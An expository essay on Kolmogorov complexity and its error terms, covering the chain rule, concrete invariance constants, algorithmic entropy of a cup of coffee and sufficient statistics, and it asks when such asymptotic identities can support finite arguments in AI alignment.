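# When asymptotic information-theoretic equalities can support arguments about AI alignment

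## Kolmogorov complexity, its identities and the size of their error terms

Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information a single object contains. For a string of bits, it is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then stops. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. As Bédard notes in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Solomonoff wanted a theory of induction, Kolmogorov a theory of information, and Chaitin a theory of randomness. The field they founded is called algorithmic information theory.

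The central results about Kolmogorov complexity are identities that closely resemble the laws of Shannon's information theory, the older mathematics of average message lengths. They hold only up to a constant, written O(1), or up to a term that grows like the logarithm of the length of the strings, written O(log n). These error terms hardly matter when the strings grow without limit. But researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, have used the identities in arguments about particular finite things, such as one neural network, one person's goals or two rival hypotheses about what a network has learned. Such an argument may depend on a difference of a few dozen bits, so the size of the error term can determine whether it holds.

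### Programs as descriptions

Kolmogorov complexity is defined relative to a universal machine U, a computer that can run any other computer's programs once it has an interpreter. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x. This program is usually written x*; if several tie, x* is the first in alphabetical order. The conditional complexity K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that makes U print y when U also receives x as input. K(x,y) is the complexity of the pair.

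A short loop can print a string of n zeros given only the number n. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2010) gives the length of this program as log n + 2 log log n bits plus a constant for the loop (all logarithms here are to base 2). For a million zeros, that is about 29 bits plus the loop. The first million binary digits of π look like noise, but the same 29 bits plus a somewhat longer fixed program can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have no such short program, because nearly all strings are incompressible. At most 2^m strings can have programs of m bits or fewer, so at most one in 1,024 strings of a given length has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself.

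The 2 log log n term comes from using prefix complexity, K(x), instead of plain complexity, C(x). In the plain version, the end of the program is marked for the machine. In the prefix version, the machine reads the program bit by bit and has to determine from the bits themselves when to stop, so no valid program can be the beginning of another. Each program must therefore carry its own length in some form. Bédard describes a simple code that encodes an n-bit string and its length in about n + 2 log n + 1 bits. Prefix programs can follow one another without separators, and their lengths obey Kraft's inequality, which states that the sum of 2^-l over all programs, where l is a program's length, is at most 1. The values 2^-l therefore behave like probabilities.

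Plain complexity, written C, and prefix complexity, written K from here on, differ by roughly a logarithm. An n-bit string has plain complexity of at most n + O(1) and prefix complexity of at most n + K(n) + O(1). *There is no maximal K-degree* (2026) uses Robert Solovay's sharper formula, in which K(x) equals C(x) + C(C(x)) up to a still smaller term.

No program can compute K. Cosma Shalizi's online notebook *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) has a short proof, which it credits to Nohre. Suppose a program P did compute K. Build a program V that goes through all strings in order of length, uses P to find the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds V's own length. V has then printed a string that no program as short as V can print, which is a contradiction. (This is Berry's paradox, the one about "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables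 or less", turned into code.)

One can approximate K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel, each for a little longer in every round, and recording the shortest one that has printed x so far. The length of that program falls towards K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has stopped falling. For the same reason, the output length of a real compressor such as gzip, plus the length of the decompressor, gives an upper bound on K(x) but no lower bound.

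### Changing the machine

All of this depends on the choice of U, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most c for every string x.

Grünwald and Vitányi give a short proof for programming languages. A Java program for x becomes a LISP program for x when a Java-to-LISP translator, written in LISP, is put in front of it, and the same works in reverse. The two complexities therefore differ by at most the length of the longer translator. Bailie's *Kolmogorov Complexity and the Symmetry of Algorithmic Information* (2016) gives the overhead in one direction as 2l(i) + 1 bits, where i is the number of the other machine in a standard list of all machines and l(i) is the length of that number in bits. This overhead depends on the pair of machines but not on x.

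### Short programs and probable outputs

If the machine reads coin flips in place of a program, the chance that the flips begin with a particular program of length l is 2^-l. The chance that the machine prints x is therefore the sum of 2^-l over all programs for x. The shortest program contributes 2^-K(x), and by the coding theorem the other programs raise the total by at most a constant factor. So K(x) equals, up to O(1), minus the logarithm of the probability that a random program prints x.

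The coding theorem rules out a string that has a vast number of long programs but no short one. The proof constructs the short program using a machine that runs all programs in parallel, accumulates a lower bound on the probability of each string, and assigns codewords of matching length. Kraft's inequality guarantees that there are enough codewords. In Bailie's version, the codeword is within three bits of the ideal length. The rest of the constant is the number of bits needed to describe this decoding machine to U.

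The coding theorem connects complexity with belief. A simplicity prior is a probability distribution that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, so that if one hypothesis has a program k bits shorter than another's, the prior odds in its favor are 2^k to 1.

### The chain rule

Shannon's entropy H measures the average uncertainty about a random variable, and it obeys an exact rule: the entropy of a pair is the entropy of X plus the entropy of Y given X. For complexity the corresponding chain rule is

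K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x*) + O(1).

Since K(x,y) and K(y,x) are equal up to a constant, x and y can be exchanged in K(x) + K(y|x*) with only an O(1) error. Rearranging gives the symmetry of information, K(y) − K(y|x*) = K(x) − K(x|y*) + O(1). Up to that constant, knowing a shortest program for x shortens the description of y by as much as knowing a shortest program for y shortens the description of x. Both differences equal K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y) up to O(1). This quantity is the algorithmic mutual information of the two strings, the number of bits saved by describing them together rather than separately.

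One half of the chain rule, the upper bound on K(x,y), is easy to prove. Let p be a shortest program that computes y from x*. Because programs are self-delimiting, a small fixed program can read x* followed by p, find where x* ends, run it to get x, and then run p with x* as input to get y. So K(x,y) is at most K(x) + K(y|x*) plus the length of that fixed program.

The hard half is proving that no joint program can beat this by more than a constant. Someone who has x* knows both x and K(x), so they can run all programs in parallel and watch for any program p that prints a pair beginning with x. For each such p, they reserve a codeword of length l(p) − K(x) for the other member of the pair. When the shortest program for (x,y) turns up, y gets a codeword of length K(x,y) − K(x), which is the length the theorem needs. Bailie wrote out a complete proof after finding the published ones flawed,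 too condensed or short of background. John Tromp sketches the same idea in *Binary Lambda Calculus*, a web note on a very small programming language.

The codeword lengths must satisfy Kraft's inequality. Adding a fixed piece of code turns any program that prints a pair beginning with x into one that prints x alone, so by the coding theorem the total probability of such programs is at most a constant times 2^-K(x). Subtracting K(x) from each length multiplies this total by 2^K(x), which leaves at most a constant. Lengthening every codeword by a fixed number of bits then brings the sum down to at most 1, as Kraft's inequality requires.

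### Why the logarithm stays

In the argument just given, the person needed K(x) to know how long each codeword should be. That is the whole difference between x* and x. Anyone with x* can run it to get x and count its bits to get K(x); anyone with x and K(x) can search the programs of length K(x) until one prints x. So x* is equivalent to x together with one extra number. Take the number away and the chain rule becomes

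K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x) + O(log n),

where n is the length of the strings. The logarithm is the price of writing down K(x), which is a number of about log n bits.

A better proof could not remove the error term from K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y|x), as the case y = K(x) shows. The pair (x, K(x)) has complexity K(x) + O(1), because x*, the shortest program for x, yields both. The right-hand side is K(x) + K(K(x)|x). If there are strings x from which K(x) is hard to determine, the two sides differ by K(K(x)|x), up to O(1).

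Such strings exist at every length. Péter Gács proved in 1974 that for every n, some n-bit string x leaves at least log n − log log n − O(1) bits of its own plain complexity undetermined. *Complexity of complexity and strings with maximal plain and prefix Kolmogorov complexity* (Bauwens and Shen, 2012) removed the log log n term and showed that, for prefix complexity, K(K(x)|x) can equal log n + O(1). No larger value is possible, since log n bits are enough to write out K(x). In the worst case, then, knowing x hardly helps in finding K(x).

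Their proof is a game on a board with a column for every n-bit string and a row for every candidate complexity from 0 to n − 1. White places tokens, and Black kills a white token either by blackening its cell or by putting a black token lower in the same column. Black may blacken at most half of any column and may place at most 2^i tokens in row i. White starts at the top of a column, moves down whenever Black blackens the cell, and goes on to the next column when Black places a token. Black has only 2^n − 1 tokens for 2^n columns, so one of White's tokens survives.

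Black's moves can record what an endless search finds. A black token in column x and row i means that the search has found a program of length i for x. A blackened cell means that, given x, the number i has a description shorter than log n − 1 bits. White's tokens serve as codewords, which keeps the complexity of the winning string within a constant of its row number. The surviving token therefore marks a string x whose complexity is about i, and knowing x barely helps to describe i.

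Zimand (2012), in *Symmetry of Information*, derives the logarithmic error term differently, with a counting proof for plain complexity. The proof uses a table with a row for every possible x and a column for every possible y. A cell is marked if its pair has complexity at most t, where t is the complexity of the actual pair, so fewer than 2^(t+1) cells are marked. If the row for x has about 2^m marks, then y is one of about 2^m candidates, and about m bits identify it given x. At most 2^(t−m+2) rows can have that many marks, so about t − m bits identify x. The two lengths add up to about t, but decoding the indices also requires knowing t and m, and specifying them takes a logarithmic number of additional bits.

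Zimand also gives an example in which the error term is as large as the quantity it applies to. Let y be a random string whose length, written in binary, is itself a random string x. Zimand's definitions assume that the lengths of the strings are known. So x gives no information about y, because it only encodes y's length, but y gives all the information about x, because counting the bits of y produces x. If y has about a million bits, x has 20, so the information is 0 bits in one direction and about 20 in the other. Symmetry of information with logarithmic slack still holds for this pair, because the slack is also about 20 bits.

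These are worst cases. The plain complexity of a random string is close to its length, so the string itself gives a close estimate of its complexity, and Zimand proves a tighter symmetry of information for such strings. An argument that applies the chain rule to a trained network or a human brain would need a reason to think that the strings involved are of this kind.

### The correspondence with Shannon entropy

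A linear inequality between entropies, such as "the entropy of a pair is at most the sum of the separate entropies", holds for all random variables exactly when the same inequality holds for the complexities of all strings with O(log n) slack. This equivalence also covers inequalities that do not follow from Shannon's basic ones. Zhang and Yeung found one in 1998, and others came soon after, according to *Inequalities for space-bounded Kolmogorov complexity* (Bauwens, Gács and colleagues, 2020). Nobody has a full list of the entropy inequalities.

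The correspondence holds for inequalities without side conditions. Many entropy results have the form "if these two variables are exactly independent, then ...", but exact independence has no counterpart for strings, because complexity is defined only up to an additive term. *On essentially conditional information inequalities* (2011) concludes that the condition needs a stated precision before the claim makes sense. An alignment argument that assumes x and y share no information must state that precision too.

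If strings come from a computable probability distribution f, their expected Kolmogorov complexity is at least the entropy of f and exceeds it by at most K(f) + O(1). The term K(f), the complexity of the distribution itself, is easy to overlook because it does not change with the string x. In an extreme case given by Grünwald and Vitányi, f puts all its probability on one incompressible string of n bits. The entropy is then zero and the expected complexity is about n, but the bound still holds because K(f) is also about n. The gap is much smaller for simple distributions. Lang, Baudot and colleagues (2022) prove in *Information Decomposition Diagrams Applied beyond Shannon Entropy* that, for well-behaved distributions over longer and longer strings, complexity and entropy measures of shared information coincide per bit in the limit. This per-bit limit still allows a gap of several hundred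 bits in any one string.

### What O(1) promises

Grünwald and Vitányi define the additive constant as the length of a fixed binary program that does not depend on any variable in the expression. For a given machine, the two sides of the chain rule differ by at most a constant c, which is the same for all strings x and y. The value of c depends on the machine, and the theorem does not guarantee that it is small.

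On any finite set of strings, any two measures of complexity agree up to a constant, namely their largest disagreement on that set, so the existence of a constant there is uninformative. The invariance theorem is informative because the same constant works for infinitely many strings. But this doesn't help an argument that compares two particular hypotheses unless somebody knows the constant.

*Complexity analysis for algorithmically simple strings* (Soklakov, 2001) illustrates this with planetary orbits. The standard theory of Kolmogorov complexity cannot establish that Kepler's ellipses are simpler than the Copernican system with its extra epicycles, although they plainly look simpler. Both descriptions are short, so an unknown constant can outweigh the difference between them, and which one is shorter may depend on the machine. Soklakov proposes restricting the class of machines, on the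 ground that human brains are at least similar to one another. This is sensible, but it adds an assumption that the theorem does not contain.

### Putting a price on the constant

Under a simplicity prior, each bit of difference in complexity doubles the odds. A margin of 10 bits gives odds of 1,024 to 1, and a margin of 20 bits gives odds of about a million to 1. A conclusion can therefore look overwhelming even when an error of very few bits would reverse it.

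For most machines, nobody has worked out how many bits are in the O(1). A small literature on "concrete" algorithmic information theory does this for particular machines. *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT*, for instance, presents several tiny prefix machines for this purpose. The most useful figures come from Tromp's binary lambda calculus, a language designed to be about as small as a universal language can be. Its programs are functions in the lambda calculus, a minimal formal system in which every computation applies one function to another, and each function has a direct encoding in bits. The figures in the table are from Tromp's web note and earlier paper, *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (2006). Combinatory logic is a close relative of the lambda calculus without variables. Brainfuck is a deliberately minimal language with eight instructions.

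| What the bits pay for | Bits | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a string to the output (plain version) | 4 | 16 to 1 |
| Printing a string twice (plain version) | 66 | about 10^20 to 1 |
| Running combinatory logic on the lambda machine | 130 | about 10^39 to 1 |
| The universal lambda machine in its own code | 232 | about 10^70 to 1 |
| Making an arbitrary string self-delimiting, on top of its code | 338 | about 10^102 to 1 |
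| Running the lambda language on a combinatory-logic machine | 617 | about 10^186 to 1 |
| The easy half of the chain rule | 657 | about 10^198 to 1 |
| A Brainfuck interpreter (in the byte-based version of the language) | 829 | about 10^250 to 1 |
| Roger Penrose's universal Turing machine | 5,495 | about 10^1654 to 1 |

These constants are minute by the standards of software, but even the smaller ones are enormous by the standards of a simplicity prior. The universal machine fits into 29 bytes. The universal Turing machine in Penrose's book *The Emperor's New Mind* takes more than twenty times the space, mostly because a Turing machine's table of instructions is awkward to encode. A 55-bit program in the smaller machine's language prints 65,536 ones, where gzip needs 344 bits and bzip2 needs 352.

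These figures are only upper bounds on the error. Each is the length of a program that somebody managed to write, and a shorter program would lower it. Tromp's figure for the easy half of the chain rule fell from 2,288 bits in 2006 to 657 in the later work, and the figure for making a string self-delimiting fell from 413 to 338. Part of the drop may come from a change in the definition of prefix complexity between the two works rather than from better programming. For comparison, Chaitin's program for the easy half, in a version of LISP, took 2,872 bits, or 2,104 with an additional built-in command. For the hard half Tromp gives only O(1), so the equality as a whole still has no numerical error bound on this machine.

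The two entries for combinatory logic make up what Tromp calls the first concrete instance of the invariance theorem. Suppose that one hypothesis has a shorter program than another in the lambda language. By these bounds, moving to combinatory logic can lengthen the favoured hypothesis's program by up to 617 bits and shorten the other hypothesis's program by up to 130. The theorem therefore guarantees that the ranking survives only if the original margin was more than 747 bits, even though the two languages are closely related and were both chosen for their elegance. In practice the two shifts probably cancel to a large extent, since both programs pass through the same translator, but that is a claim about those two programs and needs its own argument.

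The logarithmic slack is easier to estimate, up to a point. A neural network with a trillion parameters of sixteen bits each can be written as a string of 1.6 × 10^13 bits, and the base-2 logarithm of that length is about 44. A slack of 44 bits is negligible compared with the size of the network, but it corresponds to odds of nearly 2 × 10^13 to 1. Moreover, O(log n) means 44 times a coefficient, which statements of the theorems seldom give. One step in the proof of Gács's theorem about the complexity of complexity in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) has a term of 4 log n. With a coefficient of four, the slack for this network would be about 175 bits, plus a constant of unknown size.

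Whether such an error matters depends on the claim. An error of a few thousand bits is harmless if the claim is that two networks share a billion bits of structure. But it undermines the claim that training will prefer one goal to another because its description is 30 bits shorter, since the error is larger than that difference.

An argument needs a margin larger than its error term. The margin is the number of bits by which the conclusion needs one quantity to exceed another. An argument fails this test if it never states its margin, or if its margin stays fixed while its error term grows with the size of the model.

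*Does the conclusion hold on every reasonable machine?* The restriction to reasonable machines is needed because, for any string, some universal machine has a one-bit program that outputs it. Tromp reports that Leonid Levin wanted complexity measures whose constants relative to other natural measures are at most a few hundred bits. That is a fair informal standard, but it still leaves an uncertainty of a few hundred bits.

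K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, but no general method can find that program, and running it may take longer than the age of the universe. Brains and neural networks, by contrast, work with finite data and limited time. Some versions of complexity limit computing resources, but Grünwald and Vitányi remark that these lack some of the elegant properties of the original. Symmetry of information may be one of the missing properties.

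## Physical entropy and the structure in a cup of coffee

Cream poured into coffee starts as a separate layer and gradually mixes into a uniform brown liquid. Entropy rises throughout, but visible structure rises and then falls, because the separate layers and the final mixture are both easy to describe and the swirls in between are not. Researchers have defined both quantities through Kolmogorov complexity, with the usual constant and logarithmic error terms. These errors are many orders of magnitude too small to matter for the cup's entropy, but they are about as large as the quantity that measures its structure.

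### Entropy of a single state

Ludwig Boltzmann's entropy is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that fit a few chosen measurements, such as temperature and pressure. The Gibbs-Shannon entropy is defined for a probability distribution over states. Both therefore depend on more than the state itself, and for a system far from equilibrium, such as a computer's memory, there may be no natural choice of measurements or distribution. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2023) describes a robot that flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. The Gibbs-Shannon entropy of this situation implies about half a charge of available work, although the robot actually has either a full charge or none.

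They build on a definition by Péter Gács, which gives every individual state an entropy of its own. Divide the system's phase space, the space of all possible positions and momenta of its particles, into cells, and name each cell with a string x. The entropy of a state in cell x is

S(x) = K(x) + log π(x),

where π(x) is the volume of the cell. K(x) is the number of bits it takes to say which cell the state is in, and log π(x) is the number of bits that the cell's name leaves open.

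The choice of cells determines how the two terms divide the total. If each cell is one of Boltzmann's macrostates, a list of measurements specifies it. A hundred measurements with a dozen digits each take about four thousand bits, so nearly all the entropy is in the volume term, and S is Boltzmann's entropy for practical purposes. If the cells are tiny boxes of equal size, the volume term is a constant that we can set to zero, and the entropy is just K(x). The two choices agree for almost every state, because in a macrostate that contains N boxes, few boxes have a complexity much below log N. The exceptions are states with a hidden pattern, such as a memory full of digits that a short program computed. The memory may look random, but its algorithmic entropy is only about the length of that program.

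### A second law with a price on its error

The second law of thermodynamics states that the entropy of an isolated system tends not to fall. The exact laws of classical mechanics, which are deterministic and reversible, do not readily explain it. Ebtekar and Hutter prove that if such a law f takes x to f(x), and x shares no information with f, then K(f(x)) lies between K(x) and K(x) + K(f), up to a constant. Dominik Janzing and colleagues had earlier derived the lower bound and read it as an explanation of the second law. The lower bound is consistent with the second law, but the upper bound limits the increase to about K(f), which is far too small. A law that physicists can write down has perhaps some thousands of bits, while a cooling cup of coffee soon produces more than 10^22 bits of entropy.

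Entropy can't grow substantially without randomness, and in classical physics the randomness comes from ignoring the details inside each cell. Ebtekar and Hutter assume that the cells are Markovian, meaning that the probabilities for the next cell depend only on the present one. Some toy systems satisfy this assumption exactly. Nobody has a general account of when realistic systems satisfy it approximately, though much of modern thermodynamics relies on it.

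Given this assumption, and physical laws with a short program, the following inequality holds for any two times with probability greater than 1 − δ:

S(earlier) − S(later) < K(Δt) + log(1/δ) + O(1).

This follows from a counting argument. Fewer than 2^k cells have complexity below k, and volume-preserving dynamics cannot map the contents of many cells into so few.

Entropy can therefore fall, but only by the amount on the right. The term log(1/δ) accounts for lucky fluctuations. K(Δt), the complexity of the elapsed time, accounts for systems that run in a very long cycle and return to a simple state at a set time. Neither term can be dropped, but Ebtekar and Hutter estimate the size of both. The age of the universe is less than 2^203 Planck times, so K(Δt) is at most 219 bits plus a constant for any duration up to the present. Ignoring events with a probability of one in 2^1000 adds another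 1,000 bits. To gauge the constant, they consider two programming languages so different that an interpreter for either one, written in the other, takes up 12 gibibytes, which is more than any practical interpreter they know of. Entropies defined using these two languages would still differ by no more than about 10^11 bits.

To compare this with a cup of water, take 250 grams, or about 13.9 moles. Standard tables give liquid water at room temperature an entropy of about 70 joules per kelvin per mole, which makes roughly 970 joules per kelvin for the cup. One bit is 9.57 × 10^-24 joules per kelvin, so the cup's entropy is

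970 / (9.57 × 10^-24) ≈ 10^26 bits.

The second law is about changes in entropy, though, so the fair comparison is with an entropy change, which leaves a smaller margin. When the same amount of coffee cools by one degree from 80°C in a room at 20°C, it gives off about 1,050 joules. The coffee loses 1,050/353 ≈ 2.97 joules per kelvin of entropy and the room gains 1,050/293 ≈ 3.58, for a net increase of about 0.61 joules per kelvin, or 6 × 10^22 bits. The 1,219 bits of slack are about two parts in 10^20 of that increase. Even the extremely generous allowance of 10^11 bits for a change of language is less than two parts in a trillion.

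The result depends on excluding machines that have the exact state of this cup built in. Ebtekar and Hutter rule them out by imagining a computer with a microscopic control head, too small to store such data, and hope to make the argument rigorous in later work. A loose version of the argument is enough for the cup, because only a machine with an enormous amount of stored data could change the result.

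The fact that no program can compute K does not matter here either. Nobody needs the exact complexity of one particular cup of water, since a calorimeter measures the Boltzmann entropy and nearly all states of the cup have a complexity close to it. Ebtekar and Hutter argue that a usable entropy has to be uncomputable in this way. Suppose a program could certify that some strings have high entropy. A short program could then search for such a string and print it. A reversible computer could use the printed copy to erase another copy of the same string, then run the search backward to remove the printed copy. The high entropy would be gone without any increase elsewhere, so this kind of entropy would violate the second law.

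The same reasoning explains Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that lowers a system's entropy by observing it. Suppose the demon's memory starts blank and the system starts in a complicated state x. The demon copies x into its memory, then uses the copy to reset the system to a blank state. The pair goes from (blank, x) to (x, x) to (x, blank), and all three pairs have complexity K(x) up to a constant. The system's entropy has moved into the demon's memory, and the demon cannot erase this last copy of x without increasing entropy elsewhere.

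The algorithmic second law is informative about coffee because coffee contains so many molecules. A bound with hundreds of bits of slack places no useful limit on what happens in a small system such as a 64-bit register, whose contents have at most about 64 bits of entropy.

### Why the swirls have a short description

K(x) does not measure structure, because it is highest for pure noise. Sophistication, an idea that goes back to Kolmogorov, is meant to separate structure from noise by describing x in two parts. The first part specifies a set S of strings that contains x, which captures the regularities in x. The second part gives the position of x in a list of S, which takes log |S| bits and captures the noise. The sophistication of x is the smallest K(S) for which the two parts total at most K(x) + c bits, where c is a small allowance.

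For a string of n coin flips, S can be the set of all n-bit strings, which takes only about log n bits to describe. For a string of n zeros, S can contain that string alone, which also takes about log n bits to describe. Both strings have almost no sophistication, as they should. Grünwald and Vitányi give an intermediate example, in which the best S for most n-bit strings with exactly k ones is the set of all n-bit strings with k ones.

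The program for S must list all of S's members and then halt. Without this requirement, S could be the set of all strings no more complex than x. A program given only the number K(x) could list this set's members by searching forever, so every string would have a sophistication of about log n.

Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, wanted to measure how structure comes and goes as coffee and cream mix. Their model, the coffee automaton, is a square grid with n cells on a side. A one stands for cream and a zero for coffee, and cream fills the upper half at the start. Each step swaps a randomly chosen pair of neighboring cells with different contents. They call this model interacting because a particle in a cell keeps others out. In their non-interacting model, any number of cream particles can share a cell, and each particle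 moves to a random neighboring cell at every step.

They show that sophistication stays low at every stage of the mixing. Let x be the state after t steps, and let S contain all the states that the automaton reaches after t steps with about the same probability as x. To list S, a program needs the rules, the starting position, the grid size, t and the probability level. The rules and starting position take a fixed amount of code. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, the size takes about 7 bits and the probability level about 13. At t = 10^12, t takes about 40 bits. So the structured part of the description comes to about 60 bits, plus the fixed code and a few bits to mark where each number ends. With high probability, x is a typical member of S, and everything else about it counts as noise, including the exact shape of the swirls.

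This does not rule out a small hump in sophistication, because the time t matters halfway through, whereas it is zero at the start and can be left out after complete mixing. But the hump would be at most some tens of bits high, and the identities behind the theory have logarithmic error terms of that size. For a real cup, specifying the number of molecules takes about 83 bits, and specifying the time in Planck units takes at most 203. If the cup's starting state and the laws of physics are simple, its sophistication is therefore at most a few hundred bits, while its entropy is 10^26 bits.

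S has a short description, but a program that uses it has to compute the probability of nearly 2^10,000 states, and K does not count that computation. Aaronson and colleagues point out that their argument fails if programs must run within fixed limits on time or memory, as in time-bounded versions of complexity. Observers with too little computing power to calculate those probabilities may well find structure in the cup that counts as noise under sophistication.

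Sophistication also depends heavily on the allowance c. For some strings, a slight increase in c reduces it from nearly n to a constant. One can fix this by minimizing the sum of c and the sophistication, which penalizes a larger c. This minimum is still low for the coffee automaton, because the set S just described needs only a small c.

### The structure that gzip found

For their experiment, Aaronson and colleagues used a cruder measure they call apparent complexity, which is the complexity of the image of the cup after it has been smoothed. They replaced each cell with the average over a small square around it and classified each average as mostly coffee, mostly cream or mixed. They then compressed both images with gzip, using the compressed size of the smoothed image to estimate the structure and that of the original to estimate the entropy.

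As expected, entropy rose, while apparent complexity rose and then fell. The maximum entropy grew with the area of the grid. The maximum complexity grew in proportion to the grid's width, far faster than the logarithmic bound on sophistication. The time needed to reach that maximum grew with the area. Other compression programs gave qualitatively similar curves.

However, the hump appeared in both models, and in the non-interacting one it was an artifact. Where the image shades smoothly from cream to coffee, some row of cells lies on the border between two classes. Tiny fluctuations push these cells back and forth across the border, and gzip has to record the resulting pattern. Aaronson and colleagues therefore increased the number of classes to seven and changed each cell to its row's majority value if it was only one class away. This flattened the curve for the non-interacting model. The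 interacting model's curve became noisier but kept its hump.

They also prove that the non-interacting model never becomes complex. Each cream particle takes its own random walk, and the expected number of particles in a cell depends only on its row and on t. If the averaging squares are large enough, then with high probability all the averages are close to their expected values. One can then calculate the whole smoothed image from n and t, apart from small corrections, so its complexity is at most log n + log t + O(1).

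This proof is also asymptotic, and its condition is hard to meet on a grid as small as those in the paper's pictures. With G shades of gray, the squares must be much wider than G times the square root of 3 ln(2n²) cells. For seven shades and n = 100, that threshold is about 38 cells, on a grid 100 cells wide. So the theorem explains why the complexity of a large non-interacting cup stays low, but the evidence about the small cup comes mainly from the corrected measurement.

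No one has proved that the swirls in the interacting model are complex. A proof would need a lower bound on K, which Aaronson and colleagues leave as an open problem. A compressor gives only an upper bound, and compression had already suggested structure in the non-interacting model that was not there. The smoothing is also a human choice. Aaronson and colleagues defend it by arguing that the particles interact locally, so averaging over neighboring cells fits the physics, which seems reasonable. But the measure then describes the cup at a chosen scale, whereas sophistication was attractive because it would pick out the structure without anyone having to decide in advance what counts as structure.

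They also tried to estimate sophistication directly, using an algorithm that builds a codebook of repeated patterns, but its output was noisy and showed no clear trend. They suspect that the algorithm failed because it ignored the two-dimensional layout of the grid.

### Models at every level of detail

The coffee automaton is one instance of a general difficulty in algorithmic statistics, which studies how well a set S explains a single string x. The central tool is Kolmogorov's structure function. Vereshchagin and Vitányi (2013), in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions with an Application to the Foundations of Model Selection*, define it as

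h_x(α) = the smallest log |S| among all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

Here α is the maximum complexity allowed for the model, and h_x(α) is the least noise that a model within that limit can leave. Raising α allows a more specific set, which leaves less noise. Since no two-part description can be shorter than K(x) by more than a constant, α + h_x(α) never falls noticeably below K(x). A set for which K(S) + log |S| equals K(x) up to the slack is a sufficient statistic for x. The simplest such set is the minimal sufficient statistic, and its complexity is the sophistication of x.

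Another natural test of a model is whether x is typical of it. The two tests can disagree about a particular set. *Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) gives an example in which x is a random n-bit string and S is the set of all n-bit strings except an unrelated random string y. x is perfectly typical of S, but describing S wastes n bits on describing y. However, Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, for any given limit on the set's complexity, the set that yields the shortest two-part description is also one for which x is as typical as possible, up to logarithmic terms.

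The graph of the structure function can have almost any decreasing shape. For most strings it reaches the limit with a budget of only about log n bits, but for some it stays well above the limit until α is almost K(x). Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Algorithmic Statistics*, call the extreme cases "absolutely non-stochastic", meaning that the simplest models that summarize their relevant information are at least as complex as the strings themselves.

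Vereshchagin and Shen imagine a digitized copy of a very old recording, full of noise from dust and scratches. Its minimal sufficient statistic might describe the original music and the general character of the noise, leaving the individual scratches to the second part of the description. Restoring the recording would then mean finding this statistic.

### The same model for every recording

The statistic contains information about the halting problem, the problem of determining which programs eventually stop. Ω_m is the number of strings with complexity at most m. Anyone who knows Ω_m can run all programs of up to m bits until they have produced that many different strings, and then knows that no new string will appear. No program can compute Ω_m for every m, and describing it takes about m bits.

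We can list these strings in the order such a search finds them and cut the list into blocks according to the binary digits of Ω_m. If Ω_m were 13, or 1101 in binary, the blocks would have 8, 4 and 1 members. Each x in the list falls into one block, which is a model of x. We can identify a block with 2^s members from m and the first m − s digits of Ω_m. In the example, the digits 11 identify the block of four. A block of 2^s members therefore has complexity of about m − s, and specifying the position of x within it takes s bits. If m equals K(x), these add up to about K(x), and the block is a sufficient statistic.

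Vereshchagin and Shen call these blocks standard models and prove that, at logarithmic precision, every model of x has a block that is at least as good and that a short program can compute from the model. If the graph of the structure function falls steeply just before the model's position, a short program can also compute the model from the block, so the two contain the same information. Where the graph has no steep drop, models can differ in content. For example, the left and right halves of a random string give two equally good models with nothing in common.

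The leading digits of Ω_m are nearly independent of x, the string to be explained. Suppose the search runs until it has found as many strings as the first i = m − s digits indicate. By then, nearly all programs shorter than i bits that ever halt have done so. If a program much shorter than i bits halted later, its running time would show how long to run the search, and about s more bits would then give the exact value of Ω_m. This would describe Ω_m in fewer than m bits, which is impossible. So the i digits determine which programs of about i bits halt, and they contain the same information as Ω_i, up to a logarithmic term, which means that their information depends on x only through i.

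If two unrelated recordings have minimal statistics of the same complexity, those statistics can thus contain the same information, and neither has anything to do with music. Vereshchagin and Shen write that this "looks like a failure". *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models* (2009) relates minimal statistics to the opening bits of the halting sequence, which records for each program in turn whether it halts. This is a serious obstacle for anyone who hopes to define a concept as the structured part of some data, a goal that researchers studying natural latents pursue by other means.

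This does not mean that real recordings contain much information about the halting problem. In their shorter survey, *Algorithmic statistics revisited* (2015), Vereshchagin and Shen prove that if a string has no good model with fewer than about d bits, it shares about d bits of information with Ω_n. They also prove that a random process whose program has C bits produces a string without a good model of C + d bits with probability at most 2^-d, again up to logarithmic terms. A process with simple rules and a simple start, like the coffee automaton, therefore almost always produces a string that has a good model of logarithmic size.

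The minimal sufficient statistic of a string may therefore be only logarithmic in size, in which case the error terms are as large as the statistic. Or it may be larger, in which case it is information about halting, at least where the graph drops steeply. In both cases, the statistic leaves out the swirls in a cup of coffee. The probability bound does not rule out a large statistic for a process with a long program of its own, such as one that starts from a large body of data, because C is then large. But this gives no reason to expect the statistic to contain what people mean by structure.

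### Requiring programs that always halt

Vereshchagin and Shen trace part of the trouble to an overly loose notion of "the same information". Under ordinary conditional complexity, a is easy to obtain from b if some short program produces a from b, even if that program would run forever on most other inputs. Total conditional complexity, CT(a|b), is the length of the shortest program that produces a from b and halts on every input. It can be much larger than the ordinary version. For example, the shortest program for x always looks random and has a simple model, even if x has none. When x has none, no short program that always halts can turn that shortest program into x, because such programs preserve the existence of simple models.

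A strong model of x is a set S that contains x and for which CT(S|x) is small. Equivalently, up to small terms, S is one of the classes in a simple partition of strings. If x has a meaningful first half followed by a random second half, the set of all strings with the same first half is a strong model, because the program "keep the first half and allow anything after it" halts on every input. By contrast, the natural way to find the standard block is to run the search until x appears in the list, and this program never halts on a string too complex to be in the list.

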